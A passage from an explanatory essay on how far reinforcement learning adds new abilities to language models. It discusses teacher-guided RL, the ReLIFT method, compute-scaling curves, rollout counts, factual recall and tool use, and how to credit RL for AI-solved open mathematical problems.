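Even if the total gain is real, the experiment can't separate the teacher's contribution from that of RL. Cai and colleagues compare the complete procedure only with the starting model and plain RLVR. They didn't test the teacher's solutions without RL, or the curriculum without the teacher. Either the solutions or the curriculum could account for much of the gain, since a few hundred traces can change a student's results considerably and the choice of training problems also affects pass@256.

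In the first round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from solutions to 15 of the training problems in the Beyond group, and the group shrank from 113 problems to 41. At least 57 problems must therefore have become solvable without a teacher's solution. The student may have learned a more general way of working from the teacher, or RL may have spread the improvement from one problem to others. Two further rounds brought no more progress, and the group ended with 45 problems. The number fell in every round for Qwen3-8B, but most of the fall for Qwen2.5-7B again came in the first round.

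*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) describes ReLIFT, a method that alternates between SFT and RL within a single run. During RL, ReLIFT stores the questions with the lowest success rates among the rollouts, along with worked solutions. When it has enough for a batch, it does one SFT step and then returns to RL. ReLIFT therefore does more SFT when the model does poorly on more questions, and only the hardest questions need worked solutions.

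Combining SFT with RL is sensible because SFT can make a solution likely enough to appear among the rollouts, and RL can then make it reliable. But because the combined method relies on SFT for the first step, its success wouldn't show that RL can expand a model's abilities on its own.

### More compute and larger models

Nearly all these comparisons use small models and short runs. He, Fried and Welleck's main runs, for example, each finished within 36 hours on four graphics processors. Results at this scale may not hold for longer training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that methods that look better with little computing power can turn out worse with a lot.

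That study fits a curve to a model's pass rate as RL training continues. One parameter sets where the pass rate flattens out, another sets how much computation it takes to get halfway there, and a third sets how efficiently the recipe uses computation. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted the later results, so developers can compare recipes without running each one to the end.

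However, the same average success rate can come from very different rates on individual problems, so the level at which the curve flattens is not a limit on what the model can solve. Long runs such as ProRL's also tend to change several parts of the recipe at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of training longer.

Sampling more rollouts per problem addresses the shortage of rare successes more directly. For a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 3% with 32 rollouts, 12% with 128 and 40% with 512. Chen, Qin and colleagues found that pass@k training kept improving as they added rollouts. But this approach soon requires a lot of compute, since a problem with a success rate of one in a million would need about 700,000 rollouts for an even chance of at least one success.

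A larger model may reduce the problem by starting with higher success rates, as the 32B model's results on the crypto puzzles suggest. RL would then be more productive, but pretraining would have supplied more of the ability.

### Facts and tools

Adding new facts to a model through RL is hard, because the model can't work out an arbitrary name or date by reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested RL on three collections of factual questions. The trained models did clearly better than the originals with up to 64 attempts, but their lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The paper concludes that RL mainly makes facts the model already holds easier to recall, rather than adding new ones.

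A model that can use a search engine does not need to have the missing fact in its weights. RL could teach it when to search, what to search for and how to use the results. The trained model could then answer questions that the starting model could never answer from memory, although the facts would come from the search engine.

To measure what RL added, researchers would have to give the starting model the same tools and number of interaction rounds. Even then, a model that has never used a tool may fail only because it writes invalid commands. A short stage of SFT on the command format before the comparison would avoid counting learning that format as a gain from RL.

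### Open problems and the strongest models

In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems. A model can't have memorised a complete proof that didn't exist when its training data was collected, so these results are strong evidence that such systems can do more than repeat known solutions. They don't by themselves show how much RL contributed. The necessary ideas may have come from pretraining, from expert solutions used in SFT, or from people who guided the search.

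The number of attempts matters too. If a system finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts, a developer who runs it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. With a reliable proof checker, the developer can discard the failures. The published proof doesn't show how many attempts were made.

To attribute such a result to RL, researchers need to know the model's success rate just before RL began. If the model found the proof once in 20,000 attempts at that point, RL has only doubled the success rate, but if it would have needed a trillion attempts, RL has made the problem solvable in practice. Comparing a new model with an older one can't provide this rate, because the two usually differ in pretraining as well.

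A developer can still run this test after publishing the proof, because the saved model's weights don't change. The developer must block access to the published proof and give both models the same tools, instructions and total number of tokens. If the problem is too hard to measure a success rate directly, the developer could test both models on one step of the proof at a time. This approach would also suit the Manufactoria programs.
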